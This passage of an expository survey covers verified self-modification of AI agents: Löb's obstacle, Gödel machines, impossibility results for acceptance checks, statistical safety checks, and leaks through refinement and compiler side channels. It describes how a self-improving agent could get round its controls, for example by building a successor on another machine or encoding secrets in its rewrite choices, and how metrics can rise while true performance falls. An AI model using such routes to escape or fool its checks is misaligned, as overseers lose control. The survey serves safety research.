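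The open-source project *climber* (2026) demonstrates the soundness test on a small scale. A language model proposes new axiom schemas, each with a proof that all its instances are true, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The starting logic is a simple propositional one. In one example, the system adds the schema "if the starting logic proves φ, then φ", and the extended logic then proves that the starting logic is consistent. The starting logic cannot prove this, but it has no rules about provability at all, so the result is modest. The project's documentation describes it as a skeleton that climbs one level. Lean itself never changes, so the project does not show that a checker can approve a stronger replacement for itself.

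### Candle and a 2026 attempt to upgrade it

A practical system needs a checker whose logic and code are both correct. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a verified version of HOL Light that runs on top of CakeML. HOL Light is a natural choice because its kernel has only about 400 lines. Candle's theorem guarantees that when the machine code runs, every fact the kernel prints on a special output channel is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem does not cover everything that appears on the screen.

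The Candle team carried out this proof in HOL4. Even a second proof in Candle itself could not show that the logic is consistent. In the best available result of this kind, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. They treat this mainly as evidence that they have described the logic correctly.

*svenvs* (2026), by emberian, is an individual developer's open-source attempt to build a self-modifying environment for an AI around Candle. Its opening description promises a machine-checked guarantee that safety survives every self-modification, including upgrades of the proof checker. The more detailed claims further down are narrower:

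| Change | Status according to the project |
|---|---|
| A running program adds a rule that someone has proved safe to its own toolkit | Proved, and run on Candle |
| A sound, optimised kernel replaces the running one | Proved, but never run |
| A new kernel uses a stronger logic | Depends on an unproved assumption |

The toolkit and the kernel are separate because Candle's theorems imply that code a user enters while Candle is running cannot alter the kernel. Replacing the kernel would therefore need another program to stop Candle, recompile it and resume it. emberian has proved theorems about each part of that process but has not built the program.

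The unproved assumption, *loeb_reflection*, is that a sound kernel can certify a logically stronger one. According to emberian, it would follow from Fallenstein and Kumar's hierarchy of cardinals, and the only obstacle is the computing time and memory needed for the proof. The project would still depend on the cardinals, so the proof would replace one assumption with a better-studied one.

The project advertises that it contains no uses of "cheat", the HOL4 command that lets a user skip a proof, though it can still have stated assumptions. A public server rechecks proofs after every change to the code, but it covers only the part that needs nothing but HOL4, which excludes the results about Candle's kernel and everything that runs live. The project's main contribution to this question is to distinguish clearly between strengthening the logic, which needs a reflection assumption, and optimising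 the kernel or even letting a verifier and a compiler improve each other in turn, which do not.

### Does the obstacle matter?

In an online discussion with Fallenstein, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, doubted that it does. Steinhardt agreed that no method can verify every possible rewrite, but pointed out that an agent can choose rewrites that are easy to verify. It could sort the states of the world into a finite number of groups, overestimate which groups can lead to which others, and check the simplified model exhaustively. Such techniques had already worked on fairly complex software. Steinhardt also found it implausible that human-like reasoning would run into Löb's theorem, and asked for a concrete example of a system that did.

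Fallenstein replied that the difficulty doesn't come from rewrites that are hard to verify. Analysing code in detail works when the verifier understands the code. But the first AI has to be confident about the millionth, which the 999,999th will design on principles that the first doesn't understand. The first AI can only argue in general terms that each generation builds only safe successors, and this argument includes the step from "proved safe" to "safe". Fallenstein conceded that no one could give a realistic example, because no one could yet describe a realistic AI of this kind.

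The underlying disagreement was about how much confidence informal reasoning could provide. Fallenstein doubted that it could carry an agent's values through billions of changes, even if done carefully, and expected formal proof to be necessary. Steinhardt thought that some more human-like form of reasoning would probably be safe enough. Neither had much evidence. *Tiling Agents* defends studying the simplified problem by comparing it with chess. It argues that someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power has misunderstood the game, even though knowing this is still far from being able to build a good chess program. A commenter objected that an AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one model will probably turn out to be irrelevant.

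The fixed replacement mechanism offers a partial answer to Fallenstein, because the first AI never has to prove that the millionth can be trusted. The engineers make the general argument once, from outside the system, and can use a stronger logic than the AI's. Each version then has to supply only a proof about its own behaviour until the next replacement. Engineers could relax the arrangement by also admitting new checkers that pass Milawa's test. Every proof that a later checker accepts would then correspond to a proof in the original logic, so the original soundness argument would still apply.

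This gives up only the ability to strengthen the logic. That is probably a small loss for verifying software, because higher-order logic was enough to verify both the CakeML compiler and Candle. If the designers expect to need more, they can include stronger axioms from the start.

A more serious weakness is that the mechanism controls only the replacements that pass through it. Fallenstein was thinking of an AI that might use transistors outside its own hardware. An agent that writes a program for another machine has in effect built a successor, and a check on the agent's own code will not detect it. The designers could require every such machine to carry the same mechanism, but they would then need to recognise everything that counts as a successor. If they instead let the agent build whatever it can prove to be good, the Löbian obstacle returns.

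Some alignment researchers would apply the same idea to machine learning, by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while letting what it learns become very capable. A similar objection is that the learned system might contain parts that plan changes to themselves, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

The obstacle also depends on the agent's reliance on formal proof. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but studied proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

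## Which good changes must an automatic check reject, and which bad ones can slip through?

An acceptance check can reject a successor that would have served the goal better, or accept one that serves it worse. A check that requires a proof avoids bad acceptances as long as its axioms are true, but it has to reject some improvements. Checks based on tests or statistics are more permissive, and can accept changes that do harm in cases nobody measured.

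### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that requires a proof before it rewrites itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. A solver acts in the world by any ordinary method, while a proof searcher looks for rewrites of the machine's software that it can prove are beneficial. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

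The designers give the searcher six groups of axioms. For the vaccine-store agent, they might include these:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | Each hour between 2 and 8 degrees earns one point, and running the compressor costs a tenth of a point |
| Environment | With the compressor off, the store warms by at most 1 degree an hour |
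| Mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | The agent's own code, bit by bit |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total of points over ten years |

Before the machine makes a rewrite, the searcher has to prove this inequality for a particular moment t in the near future:

utility of switching to the new software at t > utility of continuing with the current software at t

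The right-hand side includes everything the current software might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The left-hand side likewise includes any further rewrites the new software will make. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one.

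The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of logic or record what the memory contains, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If somebody props the door open, for example, the store may warm by 5 degrees an hour, and a rewrite the machine has proved beneficial may spoil the vaccine. All six groups of axioms belong to the trusted base.

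Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink, who was working on one, described some of the difficulties in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Automated provers normally assume that the data they reason about don't change, but a Gödel machine's data include the running prover. Steunebrink had built a system that offered about 50 million opportunities a second to pause a program and inspect it. He considered that part of the problem solved, but listed the Löbian obstacle among the possible remaining hurdles.

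The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If the right program is 30 instructions long in a language with ten instructions, the search may take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running that program alone. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

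### No check accepts exactly the improvements

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. A check V reads the code of the current program p and a candidate q, then accepts or rejects q. V is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

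1. Suppose V is sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Construct a program q that runs V on p and on q's own code. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

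A sound check must therefore reject this q, even though q is better than p. Anyone who knows that the check is sound can work this out. But adding the argument to the check creates a new check with a different q.

The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. The limit on compiler validators also comes from Rice's theorem.

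Their proof adds a concrete program, q, that defeats the check. They also extend the result to a seemingly easier task, in which a procedure only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals and may read the code that generates the list. Every such procedure fails on some list. Randomness doesn't help either. If a check tosses coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time in every case, a computer could turn it into an exact check by simulating all the possible tosses. Keeping the check's code secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists.

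### What a proof-based check misses

It is easy to achieve soundness or completeness alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Requiring a proof is a more useful way to get soundness. Moser and colleagues show that any such check, if it uses a fixed and sound logic, must miss infinitely many improvements. The argument compares two lists:

1. A computer can list every improvement that the logic can prove, by generating all possible proofs and checking each one.
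2. No computer can list every true improvement. Suppose one could, and let q be a program that outputs 1. To find out whether some program p ever outputs 1, we could run p while waiting for "q improves on p" to appear on the list. One of the two must eventually happen, so we would always get an answer. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can do this for every p.
3. The list of provable improvements is therefore incomplete. If only finitely many were missing, we could add them by hand and obtain a complete list, so infinitely many must be missing.

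For this score, the missing proofs all concern the old program, p. If the successor, q, succeeds, running it proves that it does, but there may be no proof that p will run forever without producing an answer. With a goal such as "never let the store exceed 8 degrees", the missing proof can instead concern q, because the claim that q succeeds covers an endless run and may be true but unprovable.

Schmidhuber accepted that the Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but doubted that Rice's theorem matters much in practice. The theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Many useful proofs could also be short. To show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile, the proof searcher only has to establish which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

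This is a good answer to the worry about unprovable improvements, but a machine with limited time also misses every provable improvement whose proof it doesn't find soon enough. Because the search is so slow, this is probably the larger loss.

### How a time limit lets bad changes through

Designers can avoid the impossibility theorem by changing what they measure. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The check can run both programs for T steps and compare the results, so it is sound and complete for this time-limited score. The program q no longer defeats the check, because q would have to run the whole check inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

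However, Moser and colleagues show that the time-limited score can rise at every update while the true score falls. If an agent has six tasks, for example, its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its time-limited score is the number it gets right within T steps.

| Version | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
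| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates makes one slow task fast but produces a wrong result on another. The check accepts all three because it detects the gain but not the loss. This doesn't require a program that refers to itself or games the check.

A refinement check would reject the first update. The original is guaranteed to get all six tasks right eventually, and its successor gets one wrong, so the successor is not a refinement. Each refinement keeps every earlier guarantee, so no series of refinements can lead to a system that fails a task the original was guaranteed to get right.

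The measured score also adds up reliably over the three rounds, but it leaves out late answers. A refinement check would also miss them if its specification covered only correct answers within T steps. The original guarantees no correct answers within that limit, so every update in the table would count as a refinement. With proof, the specification can include late answers, because someone can prove that a slow program will finish correctly without waiting for it to finish.

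Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, the longer evaluation would reveal the loss as soon as its limit exceeded the delay. They leave open how quickly the true score can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

### Checks that rely on statistics

Other checks estimate from measurements whether a candidate is safe, and sometimes get it wrong. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a check can go on approving changes forever at a limited total risk. In round n, let δₙ be the probability that the check accepts an unsafe candidate, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things:

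- The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + … is finite, which leaves some chance that the check never accepts an unsafe candidate.
- The sum a₁ + a₂ + … is infinite, so the check doesn't in effect stop accepting safe candidates.

The main assumption is that safe and unsafe candidates overlap. Whatever measurements the check uses, any range of results that includes safe candidates also includes unsafe ones. Making the check stricter then reduces both probabilities, and Scrivens shows that aₙ ≤ C × δₙ<sup>β</sup>, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Whether both requirements can hold depends on how fast δₙ falls:

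| δₙ | Total risk | Can both requirements hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | infinite | No, because the risk is unlimited |
| 1/(n × (ln n)²), from n = 2 | finite | Yes, in principle |
| 1/n² | finite | No, because the total of aₙ is finite |

In the last row, β = 3/4 gives aₙ ≤ C/n<sup>1.5</sup>, so the sum of aₙ is finite. The sum is also finite whenever δₙ is at most a constant divided by n<sup>p</sup>, with p greater than 1. In the middle row, the risk falls so slowly that the bounds on aₙ have an infinite sum, and Scrivens accepts that the best possible classifier may then meet both requirements.

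Even then, progress is slow. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ for a million rounds add up to 1. Scrivens calculates that the aₙ can then add up to at most about 87. For a check that accepts half of all safe candidates, they would add up to 500,000. A total risk of 1 is not a strict limit, since it allows one expected bad acceptance if every candidate is unsafe.

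Scrivens's solution is a check that accepts only changes someone has proved safe. Suppose engineers have proved that the vaccine-store agent's current settings keep the temperature at least 1 degree inside its limits, and that moving the settings by a distance d changes the temperature by at most d/2 degrees. Any settings at a distance of less than 2 from the current ones are then safe, so the check only has to measure the distance.

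Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe. But Scrivens estimated how sensitive the model was to changes without proving it, so the result depends on that estimate.

Every version such a check accepts is close to the one the engineers verified. The agent can therefore accept any number of changes without improving much, unless someone verifies a new starting point further away. The contrast between classifiers and proofs is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests. The distance check works because there are no unsafe candidates within the permitted distance, so the theorem's overlap assumption is false there. The theorem would not apply to a classifier that measured the same distance either. The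 designers need a set of changes they know to be safe, and a proof is one way to show that a set is safe.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check that divides a fixed error allowance among all future updates. For example, if the allowance is 5 percent, the first update might get an error probability of 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is then at most 5 percent.

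These allowances shrink quickly, so a check that gathered the same amount of evidence each time would hit a limit like Scrivens's. It could avoid the limit by testing later candidates more thoroughly, because the theorem assumes a cap on how well the evidence separates good candidates from bad ones. If the allowance halves with each update, the amount of test data for each candidate would have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates so far. The guarantee also covers only the objective the tests measure, so the true score could still fall, as it did with the six tasks.

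### Do these limits make safety unverifiable?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the much broader conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. The supporting theorem applies to any fixed rule that turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe.

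A small counterexample shows that the conclusion about changing systems doesn't follow. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. The rewrite rule first runs the program on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the successor always answers 1. Otherwise, the successor adds 2 to each of the program's answers. The rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions because it makes the program that always answers 0 unsafe, and a program that never answers remains unsafe.

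If the starting program always answers 2, its first successor always answers 4, the next always answers 6, and so on. The behaviour changes with every rewrite, but a short induction proves that all the successors are safe. For any program already known to be safe, running it on the input 0 is enough to determine whether the next rewrite is safe. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, including those not known to be safe.

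Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a correct C compiler. Leroy's team still proved that CompCert preserves semantics. Designers need a proof only for the program they are building, and they can choose a program that makes the proof possible. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the agent can use only a small, fixed set of rewrites, although the agent then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

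Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a check examines a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, some unsafe program will pass by behaving well on those inputs. This limits testing, but not proofs about code.

Another objection is that a program can rewrite any safeguard in its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct programs that can read and rewrite a complete description of themselves, and conclude that such programs therefore have no hard internal invariants. But, as Yudkowsky argued in 2006, being able to make a change doesn't give a program a reason to make it. If the program's current instructions allow a rewrite only after a valid proof, engineers can prove that no other rewrite will occur. The Gödel machine works this way, and Zhang and colleagues show that their construction is equivalent to it in a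 certain sense.

Their conclusion does hold for safeguards that are supposed to work even when the code is wrong. A programming error, a hardware fault or an attacker could alter an internal safeguard, so there is good reason to store it where the agent cannot write, as *Infinity Machine* (2026) does with the grader of a self-improving research agent. This protects the check from tampering but doesn't make it measure anything it missed before. In the six-task example, the true score falls by half even though nobody alters the check.

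## Which properties can be lost although the outputs stay correct?

In the six-task example, each update made one of the agent's answers wrong. A rewrite can also do damage while every answer stays correct. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* gives the example of a company email server whose specification lets it list an employee's messages in any order. Suppose the employee has two messages, A and B, and the server chooses the order by looking at the boss's inbox:

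| Boss's inbox | Orders the specification allows | Order the server uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions layoffs | A, B or B, A | A, B |
| Doesn't mention layoffs | A, B or B, A | B, A |

Each list is complete and in a permitted order, so the server refines its specification. But an employee who knows how the server works can tell from the order whether layoffs are coming. A compiler that serves many customers has the same weakness. Its specification allows many translations of each program, so the compiler could pick one that reveals another customer's source code.

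### One run or many

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish two kinds of requirement. We can check a trace property, such as "the list contains every message", on each run separately. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because we can detect a leak in the email server only by comparing runs, such as one in which the boss's inbox mentions layoffs and one in which it doesn't.

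The best-known secrecy requirement is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced. It requires that deleting everything done by users with access to secrets makes no difference to what other users see. The email server violates it because deleting the boss's messages can change the order of the employee's list.

Refinement preserves trace properties because it only removes possible runs. The specification allows four combinations of inbox and order, and the server keeps two of them, so anything true of each of the four is true of each of the two. But the specification kept the boss's secret by allowing both orders whatever the boss's inbox contained, so the order revealed nothing. The server removes some of those runs, so the order can now reveal the secret.

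Jeremy Jacob showed in 1989 that an implementation can be a valid refinement of its specification and still lose the specification's security, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts. Computer scientists often call this the refinement paradox. McIver and Morgan reply that it is not a paradox, because refinement preserves only certain properties, and traditional refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

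A program can also leak secrets through the way it stores its data. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes a "devious" refinement that represents "false" by any even number and "true" by any odd one. The choice of even number can then carry a message. The earlier data refinement from sets to lists has the same weakness, since "3, 8" and "8, 3" represent the same set and their order could encode other information.

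Properties other than secrecy can also be lost. Clarkson and Schneider's other main example is an average response time over all runs. If a system answers in 0.5 seconds in half its runs and 1.3 seconds in the other half, the average is 0.9 seconds. A refinement that always takes 1.3 seconds breaks a requirement that the average stay below one second. An agent's goals can easily depend on the whole set of runs in this way. Suppose the vaccine-store agent may fill clinics' orders in any sequence when stock is short, but its designers want the sequence not to depend on how wealthy the patients are. Every individual sequence is acceptable, so checking one run at a time would not rule out a successor that always serves the clinic with the wealthiest patients first.

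### Which hyperproperties survive?

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are "subset-closed", meaning that a system with the property keeps it when we remove any of its runs. One example is observational determinism, which requires that an ordinary user who starts from the same public information always sees the same thing. A violation consists of two runs that look the same to that user at the start and different later, and removing runs can't create such a pair.

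The email server's designers could therefore protect the boss by specifying one order, such as newest first. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) takes this approach and requires specifications to determine everything a user can see. It cites several verified operating systems, including seL4, as evidence that this requirement does little harm in practice. Mantel (2001) instead allows specifications to leave choices open and proposes refinement operators that preserve secrecy.

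Proving a hyperproperty usually means reasoning about several runs at once. One method, self-composition, joins a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. The proof must show that if the two copies start with the same public values, they finish with the same public values, whatever their secret values. This turns secrecy into a trace property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to violations that show up only across more than two runs. For example, if a system splits a password into five shares and can output one share per run, it takes five runs to reveal the password.

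### What the semantics doesn't record

The server's timing could still leak information after the order of the list is fixed. The server might return the same list more slowly when the boss's inbox mentions layoffs. Even if the total time is the same, it might write to memory on a different schedule, and a spy renting space on the same cloud machine might notice. Security researchers call these leaks side channels. Ordinary compiler proofs don't cover them because the semantics doesn't include time or the schedule of memory accesses.

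Compilers open side channels without anyone intending it. D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, give examples in which optimisations that people have proved correct undo a programmer's security measures:

- A function overwrites a secret key with zeros before it finishes. No later line reads the zeros, so the compiler deletes the overwriting as useless and the key stays in memory.
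- A programmer gives both branches of a decision the same amount of arithmetic so that they take equally long. The compiler simplifies one branch, and the timing now reveals which branch ran.
- The compiler copies a small function into the body of a larger one to save the cost of a call. The small function's secrets then stay in memory for as long as the larger function runs.

D'Silva and colleagues trace all of these to the machine model used in the proofs. In the usual model, a function's local variables vanish when it returns. On a real machine, their values stay in memory until something overwrites them. Deleting the code that overwrites them makes a difference only if an observer can read leftover memory as well as the function's inputs and outputs. The standard proof method would detect that difference once the model included leftover memory. They conclude that the proof techniques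 are adequate and the models need to improve. Making the compiled program follow its source in lockstep instead can make it about five times slower.

An acceptance check that compares a successor with its parent may not be a practical way to find new leaks. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) study the removal of useless assignments, as in the first example. A computer can check fairly quickly whether the removal was correct. Whether it introduced a new leak is undecidable in general, and for programs with finitely many states the problem is PSPACE-hard, which in practice usually means that the time needed grows exponentially. They offer a fast, approximate method that never introduces a leak. They also show that security follows from correctness for several other optimisations, so the difficulty depends on which rewrites the designers allow.

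### Keeping constant-time code constant-time

The most thorough work on this problem concerns cryptography. To encrypt or sign a message, some programs raise a number x to a secret power k. A common method goes through the binary digits of k, squaring the running result at each digit and then multiplying it by x if the digit is 1. An attacker who can time each round can work out k. Programmers therefore make the program multiply every time and use arithmetic instead of a branch to keep the product only when the digit is 1.

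This style, called "constant-time", requires that neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses depend on a secret. Despite the name, it doesn't directly restrict how long the program runs. A compiler can easily break the rule. In *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte (2018) found that the widely used compiler Clang 5.0, with certain settings, took a selection between two values that was written to avoid branching and turned it back into a branch on the secret.

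To prove that a compiler keeps code constant-time, researchers first extend the semantics so that each run also produces a record of every branch and memory address. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same record, even when their secrets differ. Requiring the compiled program to produce the same record as its source would be too strict. When there aren't enough registers, for example, the compiler has to keep some variables in memory, which adds memory accesses. But these accesses are at fixed distances from the top of the stack, so they don't depend on the secrets.

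The proof therefore covers four runs instead of two, with two of the source program and two of the compiled one. It shows that if the source runs leave matching records, the compiled runs do too. It can reuse the existing proof that the compiler is correct.

In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) found that CompCert sometimes added branches that were not in the source. For example, on a 32-bit processor it compared two 64-bit numbers by comparing their upper halves first and their lower halves only if necessary. The result was correct, but the branch could reveal something about the numbers. The team changed the compiler to avoid such branches and proved in Coq that the modified version keeps constant-time programs constant-time.

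That proof assumes that programs are deterministic. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) drops this assumption. Suppose a program needs a small temporary array, and the compiler decides where in memory to put it. The address appears in the record, so two runs may leave different records even if no secret is involved. Forbidding such differences would rule out many harmless programs, but letting the compiler choose freely would allow it to base the address on a password.

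They solve this by assuming that a fixed function chooses each address, using only information that has already leaked. The programmer doesn't know which function it is, so the program has to be secure for all of them. The function must be chosen before the secret is known, because otherwise it could return the secret. Conoly and colleagues proved that an existing compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, met this standard without changes. Their theorem covers only programs that finish, and it describes machine code rather than the processor.

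These guarantees also depend on the chosen record. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start the work early, which can leave traces of secrets even when the prediction is wrong. Researchers had already found that Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code, preserves the ordinary constant-time property. Arranz Olmos and others showed that both Jasmin and the general-purpose compiler GCC can break a version of this property that accounts for branch prediction. They then proved that a small experimental compiler based on Jasmin preserves that version.

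### Running out of memory

Memory use can matter even when a program handles no secrets. Suppose a controller's main function needs 32 bytes of stack memory. It first calls f, which needs 48 bytes, and after f returns it calls g, which needs 64. The program never needs more than 32 + 64 = 96 bytes at once. If the compiler copies f into the main function without reusing any space, the main function needs 32 + 48 = 80 bytes throughout, and the total during the call to g rises to 144. On a chip with 128 bytes of stack, the compiled program would overflow even though the source program would fit.

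Neither CompCert's theorem nor CakeML's guarantees that a compiled program won't run out of memory. CompCert's theorem assumes infinite memory, and CakeML's allows the program to run out. An executable that always stopped immediately for lack of memory would therefore satisfy CakeML's theorem.

To prove a limit on stack use, engineers could add function calls and returns to the trace and have the compiler report how much stack memory each function needs. The largest total for the functions active at any one time is a bound on stack use. If the compiled program only had to stay within this bound, the compiler could copy one function into another whenever there was enough room, which it could never do if the program had to make exactly the same calls as its source. For a similar proof about the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, the trace would also have to record each request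 and release.

### Two conditions for survival

A property is certain to survive a rewrite only if the semantics records what the property is about and the chosen notion of preservation respects it. The email server's requirements show how the two conditions combine:

| Requirement | What the semantics must record | Does ordinary refinement preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every message | Outputs | Yes |
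| The order doesn't depend on the boss's inbox | Outputs | Only if the specification leaves no choice of order |
| The list arrives within one second | Outputs and time | Yes |
| The arrival time doesn't depend on the boss's inbox | Outputs and time | Only if the specification leaves no choice of time |

A specification that records more than the outputs can rule out improvements. If it fixes the exact running time, no successor can be faster. If it sets only an upper limit, successors can be faster, but their speed may depend on a secret. Constant-time compilers avoid both problems by letting the record change as long as it depends only on public information. Their proofs therefore have to compare pairs of runs.

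Even then, the compiler may lose some optimisations. Conoly and colleagues consider a program that picks an arbitrary number, reads a memory location, and then prints the number. If the compiler moves the read before the choice, the number can depend on which location the program read. Their stricter standard forbids this reordering, while a looser one allows it but protects only the record of branches and addresses, not the printed number.

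Designers also have to know which quantities to record. They can add time, memory and power use to the semantics once they know these matter, but a program's surroundings may react to something nobody thought to measure.

### A menu of behaviours

Chlipala's remedy, the menu of fully determined behaviours, is a general version of the rule for memory addresses. For the email server, the menu might contain four rules: newest first, oldest first, by sender and by subject. Each determines the order using only the employee's messages. The ordinary specification also allows all these orders, but it lets the server switch between them, using one when the boss's inbox mentions layoffs and another when it doesn't. Under the menu, the server must pick one rule and always apply it. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the menu is a hyperproperty, because it is a set of permitted systems.

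In a rough calculation, three messages can be listed in six orders, so under the ordinary specification each list can reveal up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of the boss's secrets, and the number of lists is unlimited. With the menu, a server can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits in total, even if it reads the boss's inbox before choosing its rule. If it chooses without access to any secrets, it reveals nothing.

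But an agent that rewrites itself may choose again each time. After 1,000 rewrites, the choices could reveal up to 2,000 bits, enough for a message of 250 characters. Fixing the choice once keeps the leak from growing only if every successor has to keep that choice, which would rule out many improvements. The alternative is to ensure that no choice depends on a secret. This is relatively easy for a compiler, which normally finishes before the program receives any secret data. A self-modifying agent, however, designs its successor after seeing whatever data its work required, including any secrets. Its designers could run the search for successors on a separate machine that holds only public information, but then the search could not learn from the agent's private experience.

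Switching can also break requirements unrelated to secrets. Suppose the vaccine store's freezer needs to defrost every other day, and the menu offers two safe schedules, odd days and even days. An agent that follows the even-day schedule on the 2nd and switches to the odd-day schedule for the 3rd will defrost two days in a row, which may warm the vaccine too much.

Someone also has to define the set of acceptable programs. For a compiler, a condition can do this instead of a list, such as "any program that gives the same results and whose record depends only on public information". Stating such a condition correctly is hard even for experts. In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues forgot to include the choice of addresses in the record, and accidentally guaranteed that two temporary arrays created one after the other would have the same address. Someone must also decide which leaks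 are acceptable. A login program can't avoid revealing whether a password was correct, so no login program could meet a condition that banned every dependence on the password.

These are still fairly narrow judgements about what an attacker may learn. A menu for an agent with broader goals would need similar judgements about everything the agent might affect. If the agent wrote new menus for itself, someone would have to specify what makes a menu acceptable, and the acceptance check would have to enforce that specification at every rewrite.

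## When does the same behaviour bring about the same results in an open environment?

Compiler proofs compare programs, but an agent's goal usually concerns what happens in the world once its program runs. Two programs with the same observable behaviour can lead to different results if their environment reacts to something the semantics leaves out. This can happen in an open environment, which nobody has fully modelled and which may react to more than the agent's recorded outputs.

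### The exact condition

Write beh(p) for the observable behaviour of a program p, including its response to every possible series of inputs. Write V(p) for the expected utility of running p. An agent can replace any program with any other that has the same observable behaviour, and be sure of keeping its value, exactly when there is a function v such that

V(p) = v(beh(p)) for every program p.

The condition is that a program's value depends only on its observable behaviour. If v exists, programs with the same behaviour have the same value. Conversely, if programs with the same behaviour always have the same value, we can define v(b) as the value of any program with behaviour b. If the condition fails, there are two programs with the same behaviour but different values, and a correct rewrite could replace the better one with the worse.

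Demski and colleagues assume a version of this condition, which they call Policy Fairness. They model an agent as a policy, a table that gives an action for each possible observation. Some actions rewrite entries in the table. To compare policies that rewrite themselves with policies that don't, they define the effective policy, eff(π), as follows:

1. Replace a self-modifying action in π with a lookalike that seems identical from outside but changes nothing.
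2. Enter the changes that the original action would have made directly in the table.
3. Repeat until no self-modifying actions remain.

Suppose a delivery of vaccine always arrives before the store's first temperature reading:

| Observation | Policy π | Effective policy eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery arrives | Change the entry for "7 degrees" to "start the compressor" | Only appear to change the entry |
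| 7 degrees | Wait | Start the compressor |
| 5 degrees | Wait | Wait |

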